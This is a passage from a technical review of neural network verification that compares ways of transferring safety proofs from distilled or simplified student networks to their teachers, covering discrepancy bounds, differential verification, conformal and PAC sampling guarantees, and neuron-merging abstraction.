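The teacher therefore chooses the same class whenever m is greater than 2ε. The factor of 2 is needed because the student's score for the top class can be too high by ε while its score for the runner-up is too low by ε. If the student's lead is 3 and ε is 1, the teacher's lead is at least 1. If ε is 1.6, the teacher might choose a different class.

This bound can be needlessly loose for distilled classifiers. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the distillation loss doesn't penalise a student whose scores are all 5 higher than the teacher's, even though ε is then 5. Bounding the difference between the leads, (t_c − t_j) − (s_c − s_j), avoids this problem. If its absolute value is never more than η, the teacher's lead is at least m − η.

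A counterexample for the student may not be a counterexample for the teacher. Suppose the verifier finds an input for which the student's angle is 11 degrees, and ε is 3. The teacher's angle for that input lies between 8 and 14, so it may be safe. Only a student angle above 13 would prove that the teacher fails as well. Running the teacher on the input takes very little compute and shows whether it fails there. If it doesn't, the property remains undecided, because the teacher could still fail elsewhere in X.

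When a network acts repeatedly, the student can differ from the teacher at every step. *Certified Neural Approximations* deals with networks that predict a system's next state, and treats this difference as a disturbance of size at most ε at each step. A safety proof that allows for every such disturbance also covers the original system. The differences can accumulate: if one step of the student's system multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, then the two systems, starting from the same state, can be up to ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) apart after k steps. For ε = 0.01 and 40 steps, this bound is 0.4 if L is 1 and 4.4 if L is 1.1.

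### Joining the two networks

To find ε, Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, build a third network whose output is the difference between the other two. Both networks receive the same input, and their layers run side by side. The weight matrices of the first layer, the hidden layers and an added last layer are

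[W_T; W_S], then [W_T, 0; 0, W_S], then [I, −I],

where a semicolon starts a new row of blocks and I is the identity matrix. The zeros keep the two networks separate, and the last layer subtracts the student's output from the teacher's. If the student has fewer layers, extra layers pass its last hidden values on unchanged. An ordinary ReLU layer can do this, because those values are never negative and a ReLU leaves them as they are.

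The worst-case discrepancy is then the largest norm in the joined network's reachable set, which a verifier can compute or over-approximate. Over-approximating makes ε too large, but the transfer rule still holds. Testing sample inputs makes ε too small and proves nothing by itself, although some methods, such as *SimCert* (2026), derive bounds that hold with a stated probability.

If the input set X is finite and small, no verifier is necessary. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) compares a circuit from a transformer with a simpler surrogate on every input in a finite set, then compares the surrogate with a symbolic program in the same way. If both checks succeed, the program matches the circuit exactly on that set. But anyone who can run the teacher on every input can also check the property directly on the teacher, so the surrogate helps more with explaining the teacher than with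 proving the property.

In Xiang and Shao's first example, the teacher is a randomly generated network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and a single output. They trained a student with two hidden layers of 10 neurons on the teacher's outputs, and the tool NNV computed ε = 26.12, so the teacher's output lies in a band 52 units wide around the student's. All the outputs they sampled fell within this band. The example has no safety property, so it doesn't show whether the band is narrow enough to be useful.

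The second example uses the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Each teacher has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each student has two hidden layers of 10. The property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Xiang and Shao checked 27 teachers and their students. They enlarged the unsafe region by ε before checking each student, and the check returned "uncertain" if the student's outputs could reach the enlarged region. The table groups their results and totals the times.

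| Result | Networks | ε | Time for teachers | Time for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's proof transfers | 18 | 0.0013–0.0254 | 446 s | 7 s |
| Teacher safe, student uncertain | 6 | 0.0369–0.1838 | 1,783 s | 4 s |
| Teacher unsafe, student uncertain | 3 | 0.0018–0.0067 | 9 s | 2 s |

Among the safe teachers, every proof transferred when ε was below 0.026, and none did when it was above 0.036. The five teachers that took more than 100 seconds to verify, and so most needed the help, were all among the uncertain cases. For the three unsafe teachers, ε was so small that running the teacher on an input where the student violated the property might well have exposed the teacher's violation too.

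An engineer who checks the students first still has to verify nine teachers directly. That takes 1,805 seconds in total, compared with 2,238 seconds for verifying all 27 teachers, a saving of 19%. Xiang and Shao call the reduction significant, but they do not report how long it took to compute ε, and the 19% excludes both that time and training time.

### Can training reduce the worst case?

A smaller ε would have let more of these proofs transfer. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2024) try to reduce ε by retraining the student on the inputs where it differs most from the teacher. They compute ε with a joined network and collect inputs where the difference exceeds a threshold, such as half of ε. They then correct the student's outputs on those inputs, distil again with the corrected outputs as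 targets, and repeat until ε is small enough.

This was tested on one randomly generated teacher with two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons and two outputs. The student had two hidden layers of five neurons. Over inputs between 0 and 0.5, ε fell from 0.107 to 0.069, a 36% reduction. The same reduction would have brought only one of the six safe but uncertain ACAS Xu networks, the one with ε = 0.0369, within the range where proofs transferred.

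The correction formula is also odd because, as printed, it adds a positive fraction of ε to the student's output even where the teacher's output is lower. The teacher's output would be a more natural target, since it is available for every input.

Chen and colleagues also argue that ordinary distillation reduces ε. When the temperature is high and the scores are centred on zero, minimising the soft loss is nearly the same as minimising the squared difference between the two networks' scores. They equate ε with the largest difference between corresponding scores, and conclude that distillation minimises ε. But they take the largest difference over the outputs for only one input, and ε is a maximum over all inputs. Assuming centred scores also rules out the constant offset described above.

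The average error can fall while the worst-case error, ε, rises. Suppose a student differs from its teacher by 0.1 on every input, so the mean squared error is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. After more training, it matches the teacher exactly on 99% of inputs and differs by 0.5 on the rest. The mean squared error has fallen to 0.0025, but ε has risen to 0.5.

A low average does limit the worst case if the difference changes slowly and there are few inputs. Let D be the difference for a single output, and suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance, measured by the input that changes most. If |D| reaches ε at some point, it is at least ε/2 everywhere within a distance ε/(2L) of it. When each of n inputs ranges from 0 to 1, that neighbourhood fills at least a share (ε/(2L))ⁿ of the input set, provided ε is at most 2L. The mean squared error over the whole set is therefore at least (ε/2)²(ε/(2L))ⁿ,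 which gives

ε ≤ (4(2L)ⁿ · MSE)^(1/(n+2)).

With two inputs, L = 1 and a mean squared error of one millionth, ε is at most 0.063. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the same error gives an upper limit on ε of 1.97, and halving that limit would require a mean squared error 2⁷⁸⁶ times smaller. Even for two inputs, the formula uses the true average squared error over all of X, which a validation set only estimates.

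*Certified Neural Approximations* describes a network whose average error was within the tolerance but whose worst-case error was not. The network predicted 50 future states of a simple two-variable system with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, and the tolerance was 0.1. The verifier found two starting points from which the error exceeded the tolerance, and certified the remaining 99.03% of the input region. In other experiments, the researchers added the largest error in each training batch to the loss and report that this helped greatly. This reduces the worst-case error only on sampled inputs, so a verifier still has to establish ε afterwards.

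### Does the bound cost as much as verifying the teacher?

The joined network contains every neuron of both the teacher and the student. In the ACAS Xu example, it has 320 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the teacher alone. If the teacher is too large to verify, the joined network may also be too large for the verifier to bound the difference between teacher and student. And if the teacher contains layers that the verifier cannot process, so does the joined network.

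Complexity theory supports this objection. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete. Finding an input where they differ by more is therefore NP-complete, like finding a counterexample to a property of one network. In general, the comparison cannot be easier than verifying the teacher alone. If the student always outputs zero, bounding the difference means bounding the teacher's output, which is ordinary verification.

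One reply is that the engineer needs to compute ε only once. The same bound applies to every property whose input set lies inside X, so each further property requires checking only the student. Teuber and colleagues mention this use for cases where many verification tasks on a large network would take too much computation.

On ACAS Xu, verifying the students instead of the teachers saved 433 seconds over 27 networks, or 16 seconds per network. Verifying a teacher took 83 seconds on average. If computing ε also takes 83 seconds, the method breaks even at about five properties per network, assuming the other properties save as much time as the one tested and share its input set.

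That last condition excludes many uses, such as local robustness, where each image has its own X and a bound that covers all possible images would be much larger than a bound for one neighbourhood. Controllers are more suitable. To prove that a car avoids an obstacle, a verifier has to bound the controller's output at each time step, and one ε for the whole region where the car moves can be used at every step.

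### Tracking the difference layer by layer

The difference between two similar networks can be much easier to bound than either network's output. Suppose the teacher computes x and the student computes 0.9x, for x between −1 and 1. Bounding the outputs separately gives [−1, 1] and [−0.9, 0.9], and subtracting these intervals gives [−1.9, 1.9] for the difference. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size.

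Differential verification preserves this link by carrying bounds on the difference through both networks at once. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other. If a_T and a_S are the outputs of the previous layer, the difference between the next layer's weighted sums is

W_T a_T − W_S a_S = W_T(a_T − a_S) + (W_T − W_S)a_S,

plus the difference between the constants. The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the second adds the effect of the different weights in this layer. The ReLU cannot enlarge the difference, since ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) always lies between 0 and a − b. For two identical networks, both terms are zero at every layer and the proof is immediate. A verifier that bounds the two networks separately has to do a lot of splitting to reach the same conclusion.

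*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) tightened the bounds for unstable neurons, which made the method faster by orders of magnitude. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool called VeryDiff. It writes each neuron's value as a linear expression in a set of shared variables, each between −1 and 1, and keeps a separate expression of the same kind for the difference between paired neurons. If the resulting bounds are too loose, it splits the input set.

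They compared networks with pruned copies, from which they or others had removed neurons or weights. The table shows how many times each tool proved that the two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other on a given input region. In the fourth column, VeryDiff runs without tracking the difference between the networks. α,β-CROWN ran on the two networks joined into one.

| Networks compared | Queries | VeryDiff | VeryDiff without tracking | α,β-CROWN |
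|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5–30% of neurons removed, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| MNIST, 5% of neurons removed, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| MNIST, 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained, ε = 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 106 | – |

Tracking the difference was decisive with 784 inputs. It had almost no effect with the five inputs of ACAS Xu, presumably because splitting the inputs already gives tight bounds. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu must therefore have other causes. One may be that every tool ran on a single processor thread with a two-minute limit, while α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors. On the MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than VeryDiff, 110 compared with 62.

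Tracking the difference didn't help to prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. On the retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved this in 1,401 cases with tracking and 1,433 without. This may be because the first network's lead is close to zero near a class boundary, so even a small ε is too large to satisfy the rule for classifiers.

Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the first network is confident. If that network gives class c a probability of at least δ, its score for c exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9 this lead is 2.2, so the second network must choose the same class if each of its scores is within less than half that, 1.1, of the first network's. On small networks that classify particle jets, VeryDiff proved 77 such statements and α,β-CROWN proved 18. These statements can cover much larger input regions than the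 neighbourhood of a single example.

### Does a distilled student have the right structure?

Pruned copies are close to ideal for differential verification because each remaining neuron corresponds to a neuron in the original. A student trained from random weights has no such correspondence. Even if it has the teacher's architecture and computes nearly the same function, neurons with the same role may be in different positions, so the weight differences are large and the second term of the formula is no longer small. Most students in the studies above that aim for faster verification also have fewer layers than their teachers, but VeryDiff requires both networks to have the same number. Adding layers that pass values on unchanged would satisfy this requirement but wouldn't make the weights similar.

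Tracking the differences between two networks helps less when their weights differ more. Teuber and colleagues (2021) ran ReluDiff on ACAS Xu networks. It proved the bound quickly when the second network was a copy with weights rounded to 16 bits, which changed the weights by about 0.00009 on average. When the second network was a retrained one with an average weight difference of 0.48, ReluDiff was slow at ε = 5 and hit the three-hour limit at smaller values. VeryDiff's advantage from tracking also shrank as the weight differences grew, and it was smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

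*MUC-G4* (2025) found a similar pattern when reusing parts of the original network's proof to verify a compressed version. Those parts often remained valid after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, because most neurons stayed active or inactive as before. Pruning changed these states more, and the search required more computation. A student distilled from random weights doesn't start with the original network's neurons at all.

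An engineer could instead start the student from a pruned copy of the teacher and then distil. The retrained MNIST networks in the table suggest that tracking would still help, and Stanton and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a student would also match its teacher better. But the similarity that makes ε easier to compute also limits how much simpler the student can be. It would have as many layers as the teacher and most of its neurons, so verifying it instead of the teacher would save less time. Some other methods simplify a network in a way that guarantees that a proof about the simpler network also holds for the original, so they don't need to calculate ε.

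Teuber and colleagues (2021) developed NNEquiv to compare networks with different structures. It divides the input set into pieces on which the first network is linear, passes each piece through the second network, and compares the two linear functions. It over-approximates where it can to reduce the number of pieces. They tested it on two ACAS Xu networks and smaller students distilled from them. It proved equivalence to within ε = 0.05 in 85 seconds for the first pair and 109 seconds for the second. An older tool, MILPEquiv, timed out on the first pair and took 320 seconds on the second.

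These are among the few direct measurements for distilled students, and they show that the calculation is feasible for small networks. The input regions were chosen to be hard for the basic version of NNEquiv, but also because the networks were likely to agree there. For a student that classifies images of 8 by 8 pixels, the proved ε was 15, which is useful only if the top score leads by more than 30. In the later tests with VeryDiff, NNEquiv proved 37 of the 306 ACAS Xu queries and none of the 701 MNIST queries.

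The largest test on a distilled student is the 89-hour run in *Certified Neural Approximations*. The teacher learned to predict the motion of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. It has only three inputs, but five layers of 1,024 neurons and 4.2 million parameters. The student has 67,000 parameters.

The method divides the input region into boxes, replaces the teacher in each box with linear upper and lower bounds, and uses the verifier Marabou to check that the student stays within ε of them. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the box. This partly answers the objection about computation, because the method avoids an exact analysis of the teacher and never has to separate its neurons into active and inactive cases. However, the method needs many boxes, and a run on an eight-core desktop processor used 3.5 million.

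The resulting bound of 0.6 is 1% of the range of each input. That may be tight enough to prove a property that a single prediction satisfies by a wide margin, but the researchers did not prove one. The bound is of little use for long predictions, since small differences grow rapidly in a chaotic system. The number of inputs limits the method more than the size of the teacher does. With six inputs instead of three, the method would need about twelve trillion boxes of the same size.

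## Can sampling replace an exact bound on the difference?

Computing a bound on the worst-case discrepancy can take days even when the networks have only three inputs, and a controller that steers from camera images has thousands. An engineer can instead run both networks on random inputs, measure how far their outputs differ, and use statistics to bound the difference on untested inputs. This bound is weaker because it holds with a stated probability for a randomly chosen input, whereas the deterministic transfer rule needs a bound that holds for every input.

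### From images to physical states

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, apply this approach to controllers that take images as input. They study three simulated problems. A pendulum must be near upright after 30 time steps, a car with a weak engine must be at the top of a hill after 60, and a pole balanced on a cart must be near vertical after 20. For the pendulum, the teacher is a convolutional network that receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and the angular velocity. The students have two hidden layers of 20 neurons and receive only the angle and the angular velocity.

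The students can work without the image because Geng and colleagues assume that a fixed function, such as a camera, turns each physical state into one image. They don't need a formula for this function, only a test facility or simulator where they can record images together with the true states. The verifier then has to cover a two-dimensional set of states (four-dimensional for the cart) instead of a 4,096-dimensional set of images.

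They first run the teacher from random starting states and record the state and the teacher's command at every step. They train a student on these records with Fan and colleagues' two-objective method, which also keeps the student's Lipschitz constant low. A tool called POLAR then over-approximates the states the system can reach at each step under the student's control.

The next step is to estimate how far the teacher's behaviour can stray from the student's. For a starting state s, let x_T(s, t) be the state after t steps under the teacher and x_S(s, t) the state under the student. The trajectory discrepancy is

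d(s) = maxₜ ‖x_T(s, t) − x_S(s, t)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences of the coordinates. Geng and colleagues estimate an upper bound β on d(s) from samples and enlarge each of the student's reachable sets by β on every side. If the enlarged set at the last step lies inside the goal, they count the starting region as safe. In a second version they bound the difference between the two networks' commands, and let the command vary by that amount at every step when they compute the reachable sets.

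The check can fail in a region where the teacher does well in simulation. If the cause is a large discrepancy, the method splits the region and trains a new student for each part, with a stricter limit on the error. If the student's own reachable sets are too loose, the method halves the limit on its Lipschitz constant, which may increase the discrepancy again. The pendulum and the cart each ended up with four students, and the car with ten.

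### The 58th of 60 samples

The bound β comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the discrepancies are distributed. Geng and colleagues draw k random starting states, compute d(s) for each, and sort the results. For a failure probability α, the bound is the r-th smallest value, with

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. They use k = 60 and α = 0.05. The product is 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, so β is the 58th smallest of the 60 values.

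This works because the discrepancy of a 61st starting state, drawn in the same way, is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a probability of at least 58/61, or 95.1%, of being at or below the 58th smallest of the other 60. With fewer than 19 samples, r would be larger than k and the method would give no finite bound.

The 95% is an average over repeated draws of the 60 samples, but an engineer has only one draw. In about 42% of draws, two or fewer samples fall among the 5% of starting states with the largest discrepancies, so the bound covers less than 95% of starting states. In about 5% of draws, it covers less than 90%.

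### Results on three systems

To test the method, Geng and colleagues divided the starting states into small cells and ran the teacher from ten random states in each. They called a cell truly safe if all ten runs reached the goal. They also applied conformal prediction alone to the teacher, using the same data and regions but no student. The table gives the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of verified cells that are truly safe) and coverage (the share of truly safe cells that the method verified). Coverage is in brackets.

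| System | Conformal prediction alone | Students, trajectory bound | Students, command bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.793 (65.6%) | 0.884 (79.4%) | 0.577 (40.5%) |
| Mountain car | 0.636 (46.9%) | 0.830 (72.1%) | 0.420 (26.6%) |
| Cart-pole | 0.802 (67.0%) | 0.854 (74.5%) | 0.840 (72.4%) |

With the trajectory bound, precision was 99.9% for the pendulum, 97.9% for the car and 100% for the cart. The other two methods were slightly more precise on the car, at 99.2% and 100%, but verified far fewer of its safe cells.

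One student was not always enough. On the pendulum, a single student with the trajectory bound had an F1 score of 0.634, worse than conformal prediction alone. With the command bound, it verified only 6% of the safe cells. On the car, one student did almost as well as ten when Geng and colleagues used the trajectory bound.

The command bound probably does worse because its effect builds up over time. The verifier has to allow for the largest difference in the worst direction at every step, whereas the trajectory bound measures where the system actually went. The gap between the two F1 scores is larger for systems that run for more steps, which fits this explanation. It is 0.01 for the cart (20 steps), 0.31 for the pendulum (30 steps) and 0.41 for the car (60 steps).

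Geng and colleagues also added random noise to the state before generating the image from it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the angle and angular velocity lowered the pendulum's F1 score with the trajectory bound from 0.884 to 0.690. The car's score fell to 0.586, although noise of 0.1 is large for a car whose starting positions span only 0.2. Precision stayed above 97% throughout, so the noise mainly reduced the number of safe cells the method could verify.

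### One starting state or all of them?

The sampling rule concerns one random starting state, but Geng and colleagues use it to derive a theorem that, with a probability of at least 95%, the enlarged sets contain every state the teacher can reach from anywhere in the region. They argue in the proof that if the trajectory differences meet the confidence level, the set of all trajectories does too. This step is invalid because a bound that holds for 95% of starting states may fail for the other 5%, and the reachable set includes the trajectories from those states.

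Because β is the 58th smallest of 60 values, two of the sampled trajectories normally differ from the student's by more than β. The enlarged sets may still contain those two trajectories, since the student's reachable sets are over-approximations and also cover neighbouring trajectories, but the sampling rule gives no probability for this.

The rule supports the claim that the teacher's trajectory from a random start stays inside the enlarged sets with a probability of at least 95%. This probability applies to a sampling region as a whole, not to each cell in it. For the pendulum, Geng and colleagues computed each bound over a square with sides of 0.25, then used it for the 625 cells inside. The 5% of starting points that the guarantee doesn't cover could completely fill 31 of those cells.

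They also treat 95% as the minimum precision, which doesn't follow either. If 5% of the starting states in every verified cell led to failure, ten test runs per cell would find at least one failure in 40% of the cells, and the precision would be 60%. The high measured precision is therefore evidence that these students imitated their teachers well, not a consequence of the theorem.

A similar problem arises when Geng and colleagues combine regions. They claim the same 95% for all regions together, but if 64 independent statements each hold with a probability of 95%, all of them hold with a probability of only about 4%. The standard way to raise the joint probability to 95% is to divide α by 64, which would take at least 1,279 samples per region, or about 82,000 runs for the pendulum instead of the 3,840 they used. A claim about one random start from the whole starting set needs no such correction,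 because its probability is an average of the regional probabilities.

### From a robust student to a robust teacher

Image classifiers have no short list of physical variables that a student could read instead of the pixels. Indri, Blohm and colleagues (2024), in *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*, study whether a proof of global robustness for a student can still carry over to such a teacher. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC guarantee has two parameters: with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random sample, the statement fails for at most a share ε of inputs. (Here ε is a probability and not the discrepancy between two networks.)

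They train the student by gradient-aligned distillation, which matches the teacher's gradients as well as its outputs. Assuming that a verifier has proved the student globally robust, they derive how many samples the distillation needs for a PAC guarantee on the teacher's global robustness. This reverses the theorem by Shao and colleagues, in which robustness passes from the teacher to a perfect student.

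The assumption about the student is demanding. Researchers usually limit global robustness to confident predictions, which leaves out the boundaries between classes. The network must then give the same answer for all inputs within a distance ρ of any input for which its top probability is at least κ. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of formal methods for this property at a few hundred parameters. A network with no hidden layer that sorts 784-pixel MNIST digits into ten classes has 7,850 parameters. The limit may be somewhat higher for other definitions of confidence, since *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) mentions experiments with a few thousand neurons.

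The sampling argument is also hard to apply to images. It uses an ε-net, a finite set of points that hits every region of probability ε or more within a chosen family of regions. Blohm explains that Indri and colleagues chose balls in the network's input space as the regions. The number of samples needed grows with the family's VC dimension, a measure of how complex the regions are. For Euclidean balls in the space of MNIST images, this dimension is 785. With ε = 0.0025 and δ = 0.005, the general ε-net formula that Blohm and colleagues use would require about 16 million samples.

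Blohm also notes that an ε-net supports firm conclusions only about regions that contain no sample point, and that a single empty ball may have no useful meaning. The guarantee can therefore be vacuous for any particular image.

Sampled agreement between teacher and student cannot replace an exact bound on their difference. If the two networks give the same answer on about 4,600 random images, then with 99% confidence they disagree on at most 0.1% of such images. But they may still disagree on perturbed versions of those images, which a random sample rarely includes. Anyone who can compare the networks over the whole neighbourhood of each sampled image can usually check the teacher's robustness there directly.

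### Checking the teacher without a student

Blohm and colleagues check the network directly, without using a student. They draw random inputs and, for each one, measure the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input that gets a different class. They get the distance from an attack or a verifier.

A counterexample for a pair (ρ, κ) is an input with a confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ. If a large enough sample contains none, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

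P(distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min,

where p_min is a lower limit on how often the network is that confident. The limit is necessary because a confidence level that almost never occurs would make the statement empty.

The argument depends only on the two measured numbers, so the VC dimension is 2 regardless of image or network size. With ε = 0.0025, p_min = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the method needs 31,635 samples and limits the probability to 5%. With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, it needs 989,534 samples and limits the probability to 1%. For a single pair (ρ, κ) fixed in advance, about 46,000 samples would be enough to bound the chance of drawing a counterexample by the same ε of 0.0001. The larger sample makes the guarantee hold for all pairs at once, up to a maximum confidence that depends on the sample. An engineer can then look up a probable lower bound on the network's robustness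 for a new image using only its confidence on that image.

Blohm and colleagues tested 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters. On a desktop computer with one graphics processor, a run on the largest architecture took 39 minutes for a network with ordinary training and about five hours for one with adversarial training. In 211 of 230 runs, the bounds were consistent with the behaviour on 10,000 unseen test images. The other 19 runs are 8% of the total, more than the 1% expected from δ, though a test set of this size gives only an estimate. Blohm and colleagues suspect that unrepresentative splits of the data explain 14 of the 19.

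Blohm and colleagues used PGD to compute the distances for the CIFAR-10 networks, so these guarantees concern only the counterexamples that PGD finds. For some MNIST networks, they instead used the verification library auto_LiRPA. Its distances are proved lower bounds, so the guarantee covers every perturbation within those distances.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also works without a student. It estimates the risk that a network is not robust at a random input, to within a chosen error and with a chosen confidence.

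### What does the student still add?

The student seems to add little when the goal is to verify a classifier's global robustness. Using a student requires a global proof for it, which is feasible only for tiny networks, and the final guarantee is probabilistic with or without the student. Sampling the teacher directly works on networks with millions of parameters and involves no imitation error.

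The case is better for controllers. The student networks of Geng and colleagues raised the share of safe cells verified by 7 to 25 percentage points over conformal prediction alone, with the same number of runs of the teacher. This is probably because sixty runs spread over a region reveal little about where the safe starting states end and the unsafe ones begin, whereas a verifier can examine the student in every cell and locate that boundary. Ten runs in each of the pendulum's 40,000 cells came to 400,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not in a test facility with a real vehicle.

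Like an exact bound, a sampled trajectory bound can be used to check many properties, because it doesn't depend on the goal or the obstacles. Testing many properties directly on the same runs requires a larger sample, or a method such as ε-nets, to keep the overall confidence.

### Rare, hostile and unfamiliar inputs

A failure probability of 5% is far too high for most safety-critical uses, and lowering it takes many more samples. For a failure probability of α, conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 samples to give a finite bound, so a probability of one in a million requires 999,999 runs in each region. Even then, the bound doesn't limit how far the teacher's trajectory can be from the student's in the remaining cases.

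An attacker can look for these cases. Blohm and colleagues' guarantee covers perturbations chosen by an attacker, but only around images drawn at random. An attacker who can also choose the original image may pick one of the few at which the network is fragile. Geng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover altered pixels, such as those caused by a sticker on the lens, because their model assumes that every image comes from the camera function.

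Both guarantees also depend on the distribution the samples come from. Geng and colleagues draw starting states uniformly because they value the safety of each state equally, but some states may occur more often than others in operation. If a state can be up to four times as likely in operation as under uniform sampling, the probability of exceeding the bound could rise from 5% to 20%.

Blohm and colleagues prove how their guarantee weakens when the distribution changes. Let Λ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. The limit on the probability then rises from ε/p_min to

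(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a distance of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a distance of 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes it useless.

The distance Λ is probably much larger in their own experiments. They didn't have an unlimited supply of new images, so they added random noise to existing ones. In the version that Blohm describes, the noise has a standard deviation of 8/256, and the originals are the 16% of training images that he held out, or 8,000 for CIFAR-10. A simple program could tell most of these noisy copies from clean photographs, which would put Λ close to 1. In that case the theorem guarantees nothing about clean images, and the evidence that the bounds hold for them comes from the test set.

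The noise experiments by Geng and colleagues don't establish how their method performs under new conditions either. Coverage fell while precision stayed high, which suggests that they computed new bounds from the noisy images. An engineer whose camera became noisier after the analysis would be relying on the old bounds, and would need new samples to check whether those bounds still hold.

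## Do other ways of simplifying a network give better guarantees?

Distillation doesn't guarantee any particular relation between the student and its teacher, so an engineer who keeps using the teacher has to compute or estimate how far the two differ. Other methods build the smaller network from the original's weights, merging or removing neurons under rules that guarantee how the two networks are related. Under the strictest of these rules, a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original, without a separate comparison.

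### Merging neurons so that the output can only rise

In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) start with a single-output network N and construct a smaller network M such that M(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. If a verifier proves that M(x) ≤ c for every x in a set X of inputs, then N(x) ≤ c on X as well. Many other properties can be written as upper limits like this if the engineer adds a few neurons. For example, "class 1 always scores at least as high as class 2" becomes an upper limit of zero on the second score minus the first.

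The method merges two neurons in the same layer into one. For each incoming connection, the new neuron gets the larger of the two old weights, and for each outgoing connection, it gets their sum. Take two inputs a and b between 0 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(2a − b) + 3 ReLU(a − 2b).

The larger incoming weights are 2 and −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 4, so the merged network is

m = 4 ReLU(2a − b).

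Neither of the original neurons can exceed ReLU(2a − b), so m is never below y. The largest value of y is 5, at a = 1 and b = 0, where m is 8. Checking m is enough to prove y ≤ 10. For the property y ≤ 6, the verifier finds that m exceeds 6 at a = 1 and b = 0, but the original network outputs only 5 there. The counterexample is spurious, so the method has to undo the merge.

The rule works only if the values entering the neurons are never negative, because a larger weight on a negative value gives a smaller product. The outputs of ReLU neurons meet this condition, and an engineer can shift the network's inputs to meet it too. The rule also requires that raising the merged neuron's value raises the final output. Where it would lower the output, the method takes the smaller incoming weights instead. Since one neuron can raise the output along one path and lower it along another, the method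 first splits each hidden neuron into as many as four copies, each with only one kind of effect, so the network can grow fourfold before it shrinks. Merging every pair the rules allow then leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

Elboher and colleagues combine merging with refinement. A verifier checks the small network, and if it finds a counterexample, the program runs the original network on that input. If the original fails too, the property is false. Otherwise, the program looks for the neuron that the merging distorted most on that input, splits it off again and repeats the check. The loop always ends because enough splits restore the original function.

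They tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks with the verifier Marabou. On 90 queries with a limit of 20 hours each, Marabou solved 35 by itself and 58 with abstraction. The median time on the queries that both versions solved fell from 63,671 seconds (17.7 hours) to 1,045 seconds. On 900 local robustness queries, abstraction cut the median time from 15.07 seconds to 0.026, but Marabou solved fewer queries with it (805) than alone (893). On the queries it didn't solve with abstraction, repeated refinement probably took longer than one check of the original network.

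The final networks were sometimes larger than the originals. They averaged 104 neurons on the robustness queries, compared with 310 in the original (counting inputs and outputs), but 385 on the 90 harder queries, because the initial splitting added more neurons than the remaining merges removed. These networks were still faster to verify than the originals. The speed-ups may not hold with current verifiers, though, since the best of them already solves every ACAS Xu instance in the competition.

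The rules above also depend on the ReLU. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, present a reduction that works for any activation function applied to each neuron separately, such as tanh. Their program reduces the network while verifying it and automatically chooses how much to merge. They report that it can cut the number of neurons to a fraction of the original while loosening the bounds only a little, and that verification time falls to a similar degree.

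Other methods run the network on sample inputs to decide which neurons to merge. *DeepAbstract* (2020) clusters neurons that behave similarly on some inputs and transfers the verification results back to the original network. It could remove a larger share of the neurons in larger networks. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional on a sample batch and estimates the resulting error. Merging based on samples gives a guarantee only if there is a proved bound on the error.

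### Merging equal or nearly equal neurons

If two neurons always have the same output, merging them doesn't change the network's output. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives a rule for finding such neurons from the weights alone. Suppose two neurons in the first layer have identical incoming weights and constants, so that both output h. In the next layer, one neuron weights these outputs by 1 and 3, and another weights them by 2 and 2. Both receive 4h, so these two neurons can also be merged if they are otherwise identical.

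Neurons in a layer can merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Prabhakar's algorithm starts with large groups and splits them until every group meets these conditions. This produces the smallest network that the conditions allow, with exactly the same outputs as the original. But training rarely produces weights that match exactly, and Prabhakar acknowledges that the reduction is limited.

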